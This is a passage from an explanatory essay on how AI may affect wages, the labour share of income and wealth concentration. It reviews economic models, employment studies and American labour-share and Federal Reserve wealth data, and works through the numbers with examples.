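The estimates also seem to depend on the units used to measure capital. The formula compares dollars of capital with hours of work. With $200 of capital for each hour and a labour share of 60%, its simplest version predicts that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2%. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, the 200 becomes 0.2 and the formula predicts that wages fall by about 2%. A real effect can't depend on the choice of units. To avoid this problem, we would need to know how much capital it takes to replace an hour of work in the tasks that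 firms automate next. That amount is the main thing in dispute, and we can't work it out for today's AI from data that end in 2021 at the latest.

Autor and Kausik's argument also assumes competition, meaning that firms pay workers and investors according to what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce twice as much. If the labour share falls because firms use market power to raise prices, they expect wages to fall, since workers get a smaller share with no extra output to make up for it. They also warn that a lower labour share makes income and wealth more unequal even if wages rise, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

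### Bottlenecks and new tasks

Human work might stay valuable because AI can't do all of it. Jones and Tonetti describe tasks as weak links, meaning that more of one task can't make up for too little of another. An estate agency may use AI to value houses and draft contracts almost for free, but it can't sell more houses than its staff can show. As the automated work gets cheaper, a growing share of the cost of each sale goes to the staff who show the houses, so the labour share may rise.

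The labour share therefore depends on the balance between two effects. Jones and Tonetti cite earlier work by B. Jones and X. Liu, who found that automating more tasks raises capital's share, while improving machines on tasks they already do lowers it. If the two effects cancelled out, machines could keep improving while the labour share stayed stable.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains in growth only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth becomes explosive around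 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Choosing a hypothesis is also a task that AI might automate, so the limit in Jones's example may be temporary.

Bottlenecks also matter within a single job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* argues that when a job's steps depend on one another, the share of them exposed to AI can be a poor guide to what happens to the job.

The theory in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes the effort of handing work from one step to the next. For example, suppose AI could do 12 of a paralegal's 20 tasks. If the 12 follow one another, the law firm can give them all to the AI at once. If they alternate with tasks that need a person, the paralegal has to brief the AI and check its work repeatedly, which may take more time than it saves.

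Economists disagree about how much new tasks help. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat them as extra work for people. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and count most inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox and plough. If tasks are weak links, a new essential task could even reduce output by adding another possible bottleneck. New tasks raise the labour share only if people do them, so AI that can learn a new task as fast as a person can would remove much of their benefit to workers.

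### If AI could do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen if AI could do all valuable work and the supply of computing power kept growing. Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which need not expand for the economy to grow. He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing energy and advancing science, and that supplementary work may include hospitality and crafts.

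He concludes that AI would eventually do all the bottleneck work. If some of that work required people, their fixed number would hold back the economy even as computing power kept growing, so it would be worthwhile to use some of that power to do their work. People might keep some of the supplementary work.

Wages would not fall to zero, because computing power costs money. If it takes $30 of computing to match an hour of an accountant's work, an employer would pay her up to $30 an hour but no more, however rich the economy became. Total output would keep growing with the supply of computing power, so the labour share would approach zero. For example, the labour share would be at most 10% if computers could do nine times as much work as all people together, and at most 0.1% if they could do 999 times as much.

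Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Competing employers would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn there.

This argument covers workers as a group, and individual workers could still lose a great deal. If AI becomes able to do a profession's last remaining task when there is already plenty of computing power, pay in that profession drops suddenly. Pay falls more gradually if firms have to wait for enough computing power. The argument fails if workers in the zone need something scarce that the AI economy also wants, such as land or energy, although Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of these. Yango gets a different answer for near-perfect substitutes because his formula has workers and AI sharing a fixed stock of buildings and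 machines.

### Other reasons for the falling labour share

The American labour share began to fall long before generative AI, and several explanations for the decline don't involve automation.

Rising rents can increase capital's share of income without any automation. National accounts count rent as income from capital, including an estimate of the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, cites a 2015 study by the economist Matthew Rognlie which found that housing and mark-ups account for much of the measured rise in the capital share.

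A mark-up is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its costs. If a product costs $60 in wages and $40 in capital and sells for $100, the labour share is 60%. If the firm gains enough market power to charge $115, the labour share drops to about 52% with the same staff and machines.

The growth of dominant firms can lower the national labour share even if no firm changes how it works. If one company pays 70% of its income to workers and another with the same income pays 50%, their combined labour share is 60%. If the second company grows until it earns 80% of their combined income, the share falls to 54%, the same as in the automation example.

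Globalisation can also shift income from workers to owners. A clothing company that moves its sewing abroad but keeps its brand at home pays less in wages at home, while its profits may stay there. Autor and Kausik also list weaker unions and demographic change among the leading explanations for this change.

A decline in the labour share has too many possible causes to be the "surefire marker" that firms have adopted AI agents, as Prakken calls it. He also shows that taxes can distort the figure. Customs duties go to the government rather than to workers or owners, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes them in the total by which it divides workers' pay. The recent rise in American tariffs therefore lowers the Bureau's measure of the labour share without making owners any richer. After correcting for this, Prakken concludes that the fall many people expect from AI hasn't happened yet.

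The cause of a fall in the labour share also matters for wages. If software has made firms more productive, workers may be earning more than they otherwise would, as Autor and Kausik argue. If firms have raised their mark-ups, workers pay higher prices and get nothing in return. The share could fall by the same amount in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show whether workers are better or worse off.

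## What studies of jobs and pay have found

In theory, AI could lower workers' pay, raise it, or raise it while cutting their share of income. Economists have looked for these effects in payroll records, official registers and surveys. Most of their studies measure jobs or pay, so they can miss a shift of income to owners. If output grows while pay and employment stay the same, labour's share of income falls, but the wage data don't change.

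### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They follow the full-time staff of a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of each occupation's tasks that researchers made with GPT-4.

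Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no evidence that AI has displaced workers across the economy.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

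This gap arose because hiring dropped more in exposed occupations after 2022, not because firms dismissed people. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and that rate fell at least as much as it did in other jobs.

The 19% also applies to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, so the missing workers amount to about 1% of all jobs. Even if they would all have earned the average wage, none found other work, and output stayed the same, a labour share of 53% would fall by only about 0.6 of a percentage point.

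Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Compared occupations with similar | Shortfall in job growth, in percentage points |
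|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, which has two possible explanations. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjusted figure is the better one. Or AI may be good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation.

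The study's headline figure of 19% is not adjusted for what was happening at each firm, unlike the declines of 13% and then 16% reported in earlier versions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement* that adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how they set up the calculation. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

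Interest rates are the most common rival explanation. Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research point out that AI could do very little in 2022 and that the Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, months before ChatGPT came out. But adjusting for interest rates barely changed the gap, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. A Brookings commentary lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including pandemic over-hiring, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

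The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards handing tasks over. Among workers over 40, it grew slightly more in occupations where people mostly worked with the model. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

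However, chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) kept the method of an employment study fixed and changed only the AI company's usage data, and the estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer product and data from its business product gave effects with opposite signs. When they reweighted the data to match the American workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% to 93%. This objection mainly affects the finding about handing tasks over, because the 19% gap is based on GPT-4's ratings, not usage data.

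### Workers and firms that actually use AI

An exposure score does not show whether anyone in an occupation uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey workers about their AI use in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered, and the researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

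"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after chatbots arrived. The differences in earnings, hours and hourly pay were all close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Daily users and people who reported large time savings had no measurable gains either.

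Work itself did change. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. In the task model, new tasks like these are a source of demand for labour. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to raise average earnings. Chatbots may also not have caused these moves, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for a better job.

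The labour share can fall even if the effect on pay is zero. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, offered training and had their own chatbots, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. If employers turned that time into extra output without raising pay, owners or customers got the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on firms' finances stop in 2022.

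Makridis and Johnston, two American economists, object that Danish pay may react more slowly because collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish workers and only 12% of Americans. This objection is weaker than it looks, because most workers in the Danish study negotiate their pay every year, and Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in the occupations with the most flexible pay.

Executives report small effects too. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance executives, most of them questioned between November and December 2025. Weighted to represent the economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to cut staff and small ones to add a few. The executives expected routine clerical jobs to shrink by more than 2 percentage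 points as a share of employment over three years, with engineers and data analysts making up part of the difference. The survey has the advantage of asking about AI directly, but executives may not know how much of a change AI caused, or may attribute cuts to AI because that is more flattering than admitting to weak sales.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers, on average, see a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

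### How the findings fit together

These results look contradictory mainly because the researchers compared different things. Suppose a city has ten accountancy firms that each hire ten graduates a year. Five of them start to use AI and need fewer graduates for each client, but they win clients from the other five and hire eight graduates each. The other five lose clients and also hire eight each.

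Studies of how AI affects accounting jobs could reach different results and all be right, because they measure different things. In one hypothetical case, a study comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, as the Danish one does, would find no effect on hiring. A study comparing accountants with nurses, as the Stanford one does, would find that hiring of accountants fell by 20%. A study of the whole industry might find that it grew because cheaper accounts brought in new customers. Pay for accountants who already had jobs might not change.

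Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but it fell about equally at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that didn't. The accountancy example can explain this only if both groups of firms happened to cut hiring by the same amount. Firms without AI might also hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it soon. A simpler explanation is that something other than AI reduced hiring everywhere, and the Danish result is probably the strongest evidence for that view.

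The Danish evidence is also old by the standards of this technology, since the records end in December 2024, when most users had a chatbot that answered questions and few had agents that could finish a day's work. The American gap has widened since then. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also describes a study by Dominski and Lee, who used a national household survey and found that rising exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. In *AI and the US labour market* (2026), Moder and Pommer, two economists writing for the European Central Bank, consider the effect on total American employment muted so far but see growing evidence of harm to particular groups.

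### How much of the extra output workers received

Makridis and Johnston come closest to testing whether AI shifts income from workers to owners. They used official records covering more than 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. For each industry in each state, they calculated AI exposure from the mix of occupations before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the oil industry in Oklahoma. The study then compared how more and less exposed state industries changed over time, after removing changes common to a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

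By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger wage bill. Makridis, in *Industries most exposed to AI are not only seeing productivity gains*, likens one standard deviation to the difference in exposure between a paramedic and a public relations manager. Dividing output and the wage bill by the number of jobs gives about 5.9% more output per worker and a 0.9% higher average wage. Workers in more exposed industries were therefore slightly better off, but they received little of the industry's gains.

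Assuming that wages start at 60% of output, Makridis and Johnston correctly calculate that workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar. But their claim that exposure lowers the labour share by five percentage points doesn't follow from their numbers. The table repeats the calculation, and its last column uses the smaller rise in output, 7%, from the abstract of their working paper, *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026).

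| | Before | Output up 10% | Output up 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 107 |
| Wage bill (up 4.8%) | 60 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Everything else | 40 | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Workers' part of each extra dollar | | 29 cents | 41 cents |

With their own figures, the labour share falls by nearly 3 points. The figure of five probably comes from subtracting 4.8% from 10%, which gives the fall as a percentage of the old share, and 5% of a 60% share is 3 points. If output rose by only 7%, the share would fall by little more than 1 point. The abstract gives no figure for the wage bill, so the last column uses the article's 4.8%, and the true combination of output and wage bill growth may differ. The share falls in every version, but the size of the fall depends on the gap between two uncertain estimates.

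The other 71 cents also have to cover worn-out equipment, rent, interest and some taxes, so Makridis and Johnston oversimplify when they say the money goes to capital "as profits". Their method compares industries, so it can't show how much AI has changed the national labour share. An exposed industry may have grown partly by taking customers from a less exposed one.

Employment rose by about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it. Where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. Almost all the job gains came from states where people change jobs often, which fits Makridis and Johnston's view that AI helps workers mainly by letting them move to growing firms.

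The timing of the gains in output and employment is hardest to explain, because they began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. But GitHub did not put Copilot on general sale until mid-2022, and it seems unlikely that such tools were used widely enough in 2021 to change the output of whole industries.

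The pandemic may be a better explanation. An industry scores high on exposure if many of its workers write, code or handle data, and those are also the people who could work from home. If, within one industry, the states with more office staff recovered faster in 2021, the controls for state and industry would not remove that difference, and it would be counted as an effect of AI. The estimated effect began before AI had reached most workplaces, which is a good reason to doubt the size of the later effects as well.

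In a separate study, Makridis and colleagues used data on how often people say they use AI instead of exposure scores. Each extra percentage point of frequent users in an industry went with 0.1% to 0.2% more output and 0.2% to 0.4% more jobs. If jobs grew faster than output, output per worker fell, whereas in the first study output grew much more than employment. Unless wages also dropped, the labour share would have risen. These are only associations, and growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, but they leave only one study design as evidence for a shift of income to owners.

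### The American labour share

The national labour share has fallen a long way, mostly before generative AI. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for nonfarm business, it was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to Axios. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached a new low of 52.7%, just below the second quarter's 52.8%, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

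The labour share has therefore fallen by about 11 points since 2000. Roughly 7 points or more of that fall came before ChatGPT, so AI could explain no more than about 4, and the finance executives' answers suggest that it explains much less. Baslandze and colleagues calculated from firms' revenue and employment that AI raised output per worker by 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025, depending on the sector. If workers got none of that gain, the labour share would fall by the same percentage, or 0.2 to 0.4 of a point. It fell by 0.9 of a point between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone. AI may be having more effect than executives think, especially through the companies that build it, but a drop that fast probably has other causes too.

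Productivity, measured as output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than in the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947. The strong quarter could be the start of an AI boom or an ordinary fluctuation.

Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. Workers' share of national income shrank and corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

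### Pay gaps within a job, and getting the job at all

AI can also change how pay is divided among workers. In several experiments, it helped the weakest workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents whose company gave them an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

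These experiments measure performance, and pay may not change with it, as the Danish results show. If it does, the pay gap between experienced and newer workers could close because experienced workers lose the premium they earned for being better. A narrower gap within an occupation also leaves out anyone who never got into it.

Suppose an office employs four juniors at $40,000 and four seniors at $80,000. AI makes juniors more productive, so the office raises their pay to $48,000 but now needs only two. The other two find work elsewhere at $30,000. Inside the office, seniors used to earn twice as much as juniors and now earn 1.7 times as much. Average pay there has risen from $60,000 to about $69,000. But among the original eight people, the four seniors now earn slightly more than twice what the other four earn on average, so the gap has grown.

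In the United States, Makridis and Johnston found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised hourly wages by 1.4% for workers aged 22 to 30 and by 0.95% for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer of the youngest workers get exposed jobs, with little change in base pay. Both findings could be true if employers have become choosier, since the young people they still hire would be those who command higher pay. Nobody has shown this directly, and the two studies cover different years and age groups.

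The pay gap between graduates and others appears to have widened slightly. In Makridis and Johnston's study, graduates gained 1.4% and non-graduates 0.46%, which is about $1,100 a year for a graduate on $80,000 and $180 for a non-graduate on $40,000. Black workers gained more than others (1.4% against 0.5%), and women slightly more than men.

AI's effect on gaps between occupations depends on which firms grow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Within a firm, AI moved employment away from highly paid occupations. But the firms that adopted it grew faster and already employed more people in highly paid jobs, so the share of such jobs in the whole economy rose. AI can therefore appear to reduce inequality between occupations within single firms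 but increase it across the economy. Most of those years came before generative AI, which may not follow the same pattern.

Experience seems to be gaining value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and knowledge they gain only through practice. Among experienced workers, employment grew faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. Young people usually gain that knowledge in junior jobs, which firms in occupations exposed to AI are now filling less often. An accountancy firm that stops hiring graduates in 2026 saves money at once, but in 2031 it will have to hire accountants with five years' experience from other firms. If its rivals have also stopped hiring graduates, those accountants will be scarce and expensive, and the pay gap between them and everyone else will grow.

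## How a larger share for owners becomes concentrated wealth

Higher profits concentrate wealth only if a small group owns most of the capital and that group's wealth grows faster than everyone else's. If every household owned an equal stake in every company, higher profits would enrich them all by the same amount. If a few owners collected the profits but spent them all, the gap between their incomes and other people's would widen, but their savings would stay the same.

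Suppose the top 1% own 30% of all wealth. If their wealth and everyone else's both grow by 5%, they still own 30%. If theirs grows by 8% and everyone else's by 5%, they own 30.6%.

Owners' wealth can grow because they save part of their income and buy more assets, or because the assets they already own rise in price. Saving builds wealth slowly, but asset prices can jump. A company that earns $10 million a year might be worth $100 million. If investors decide that AI will soon raise its profits to $15 million a year, its value may rise to $150 million within days, before it has earned anything extra.

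### Automation and the return to wealth

In many older models of the economy, automation can't raise the return on wealth for long. High returns encourage people to save, firms build more machines and offices with the money, and the return falls back to its old level. In the long run the gains go to workers, who now have more equipment to work with.

*Uneven Growth* (2022), by Restrepo, Benjamin Moll and Lukasz Rachel, studies what happens when this adjustment is incomplete. In their model, fortunes don't last forever, so new savers have to keep rebuilding the stock of capital. People will hold the extra capital that automation requires only if the return stays higher than before. Owners therefore keep part of the gain permanently, and wages may stagnate. Wossnig describes the theory as generalising the economist Thomas Piketty's comparison between r, the return on capital, and g, the economy's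 growth rate.

A simplified version shows why a small change in the return matters so much at the top. Say that everyone starts with the same wealth, and that each fortune grows at a rate m a year after allowing for economic growth. Each year it also has a probability d of coming to an end, and a new one then starts from the beginning. In the long run,

share of wealth held by the top 1% = 0.01^(1 − m/d)

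If m is 3% and d is 4%, the top 1% own about 32% of all wealth. If automation raises m to 3.2%, they own about 40%. The oldest fortunes gain most because the higher return has compounded the longest.

This process takes generations. Even at 3.2% a year, a fortune needs about 72 years to grow tenfold. Higher returns could therefore make wealth much more concentrated by the end of the century, but a sharp rise in concentration within three or four years has to come mostly from asset prices.

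Returns also differ between owners. Wossnig sets the standard deviation of households' returns at about 5 percentage points, based on a study by Fagereng and colleagues. If two families each start with $1 million, and one earns 3% a year and the other 8%, after 20 years they have $1.8 million and $4.7 million. The second family's share of their combined wealth rises from 50% to 72%. In Wossnig's simulation, a family's advantage fades by about half every eight years, so the real gap would be smaller. The spread of returns affects inequality in his model more than wealth tax avoidance does.

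It also matters in which country the owners live. In Bayraktar's model, households receive the ordinary return on capital plus their part of the profits from automation:

household return = return on capital + (domestic ownership share × automation profits ÷ capital)

If capital is 400 and automation profits are 8, full domestic ownership would add 2 percentage points to the return on capital, and one-quarter domestic ownership would add half a point. Bayraktar compares a scenario in which automation raises consumption with one in which it lowers both consumption and the capital stock, and places the United States near the boundary between them. He says the scenarios are not estimates.

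Wossnig simulates a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom. In the simulation, licence fees worth about an eighth of output go abroad, and foreigners end up with about 70% of the country's capital. Statistics on how British households divide their wealth would not show most of this, because they do not cover foreign owners.

### Narrower wage gaps and wider wealth gaps

In *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli combine household data with a task model. Earlier automation widened gaps in wages and wealth. They argue that AI might narrow the wage gap because it can do more of the work of highly paid people. But those people also own more shares and other capital, so a higher return on capital benefits them most.

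If the annual return on investments rises by one percentage point, a lawyer with $500,000 invested gains $5,000 a year, which makes up half of a $10,000 cut in her salary. A clerk with $5,000 in savings gains $50 from the same rise.

The effect on wealth is larger when the model lets firms choose how much AI to adopt. If software can do an hour of a lawyer's or a clerk's work for $15, a firm saves $85 an hour by replacing a lawyer who costs $100 an hour, and $5 an hour by replacing a clerk who costs $20 an hour. Firms therefore adopt more AI when it can do expensive work, which raises profits further.

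Whether the wage gap narrows depends on whether AI replaces highly paid workers or makes them more productive. Rockall and colleagues find that AI is also well suited to helping with these workers' tasks, so their wages might rise instead. The American evidence points slightly that way, since graduates' pay gained more from exposure to AI than other workers' pay did. In that case, the wage and wealth gaps would both widen. The prediction about wealth is therefore more reliable than the one about wages, although it comes from a simulation and assumes that high earners keep their investments.

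### A rise in share prices, worked through

A rise in share prices can concentrate wealth without making anyone poorer. Suppose total household wealth is 100, of which 33 is in shares and share funds that people own directly. The top 1% own 32 of the 100, including half of the shares. The table shows what happens if share prices rise or fall by 20% and nothing else changes.

| | Before | Shares up 20% | Shares down 20% |
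|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%: shares | 16.5 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| Top 1%: other wealth | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Everyone else: shares | 16.5 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| Everyone else: other wealth | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Total wealth | 100 | 106.6 | 93.4 |
| Top 1%'s share of all wealth | 32.0% | 33.1% | 30.7% |

Both groups gain 3.3 when stock prices rise, but the gain makes the top 1% about 10% richer and everyone else about 5% richer. The top 1%'s share of wealth rises because it owns 50% of stocks but only 32% of all wealth. If it owned 32% of stocks, a boom of any size would leave its share of wealth unchanged.

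These figures are close to the American ones. A record 33% of household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. The top 1% own about 51% of shares and funds, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

### The Federal Reserve's figures

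The standard source on how wealth is distributed among American households is a quarterly Federal Reserve series that begins in 1989. The *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Federal Reserve knows the total value of households' assets and debts each quarter, but surveys who owns them only every three years. The Federal Reserve interpolates ownership for the quarters between surveys and forecasts it for the quarters after the latest survey.

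The top 1% of households held 32.5% of all wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025 and the highest figure in the series, according to *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Over the same period, the share held by the bottom half of households fell from 2.5% to 2.3%. The top 0.1% held 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

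Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculated that the average household in the top 0.1% now has about $204 million, 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1%. That ratio was 6.2 at the end of 2019. More than half of the top group's assets are in stocks and funds, while the rest of the top 1% hold a larger share of their assets in property and pension plans.

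Household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and rising share prices accounted for $10.7 trillion of that (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*). The wealth of the top 1% had fallen slightly in the previous quarter.

A change of 0.8 percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty of the series. Yardeni Research's *Distribution of Household Wealth in the US* (2023) puts the top 1%'s share at 30.5% for the third quarter of 2023. Three months later, the official figure for that quarter was 29.8%, after the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it divided several assets among households. The figures since the last survey are forecasts based on old information about who owns what, so the next survey could change them by a similar amount.

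Other methods give different estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Wealth concentration levels and growth* (2020) compares the Federal Reserve's own survey with estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who infer wealth from tax records. Between 1989 and 2010, the top 1%'s share rose from 26.5% to 30.2% in the survey and from 27.2% to 39.5% in the tax-based estimates, an increase more than three times as large. A share that is the highest since 1989 in the Federal Reserve's quarterly series may therefore not be the highest by other measures.

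### How much of the rise is due to AI

Most of the rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth came before the AI boom. The share was 22.8% in 1989, according to a chart of Federal Reserve data on the graphics site Voronoi, and 29.7% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, according to FRED's *Share of Total Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. It rose about 7 points over those 33 years and has risen another 2.8 points in the three and a half years since.

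Share ownership was already unequal in 1989, when the top 1% held 42.7% of shares and funds, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The figure first passed 50% in 1995, fell to about 39% in 2001 and was back at 50% by 2014. In early 2024 it was 49.6%, lower than before the pandemic. AI has therefore not made share ownership much more unequal so far, but it has helped to raise the price of shares, about half of which the top 1% already held.

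Wealth inequality has grown faster since 2022, which is consistent with AI raising share prices. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that wealth inequality levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, before three years of stock market gains pushed it up again. CBS News attributes the strong market of 2025 largely to investment in AI. In September 2025, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the return since ChatGPT's release on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

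As a rough estimate, if share prices caused all of the 2.8-point rise, and AI companies caused three quarters of the gain in share prices, AI accounts for about 2 points. That is roughly a fifth of the increase in the top 1%'s share since 1989.

This estimate may be too high. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon count as AI companies but earn much of their money from other businesses. Without AI, investors would also have put some of the same money into other shares. The comparison starts in 2022, when share prices had just fallen sharply, so part of the later rise was a recovery.

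It may also be too low. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve's data assume every group holds the same mix of stocks. If the founders and early investors of AI companies are mostly in the top 0.1%, the series attributes some of their gains to other shareholders. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, went public, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). A trillion dollars is about 0.5% of all American household wealth. But investors were also buying a share of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so his fortune can't be attributed to AI alone.

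Very little of this wealth depends on profits that AI has already earned by replacing workers. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect. The top 1%'s share of wealth could therefore rise even if AI never lowered labour's share of income, and could fall again if investors came to expect lower profits.

In the worked example, shares that have risen by 20% need to fall by only about 17% to bring the top 1% back to 32%. But a real crash may not reduce inequality as much, because it can also destroy jobs and lower house prices. After the housing crash of 2008, the bottom half's share of wealth dropped below 1%, as Beren notes, because most of what those households own is in mortgaged homes. If a house is worth $200,000 and the mortgage is $180,000, a 10% fall in the house's price wipes out the owner's equity. In the tax-based estimates, the top 1% owned a larger share of wealth in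 2010 than in 2007. An AI crash confined to the stock market would probably narrow the gap, but one that caused a deep recession might widen it.

### Gains at the bottom, and shares in pension plans

Since the end of 2019, the wealth of the bottom half of Americans has grown by a larger percentage than that of any other group. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*, a Wall Street Journal article (Ensign and Lahart, 2026), attributes most of this growth to rising home values and pandemic relief payments. The top 0.1% more than doubled their wealth in the same period, so the bottom half must have done so too. Whether the AI years have left poorer Americans behind therefore depends on which year the comparison starts.

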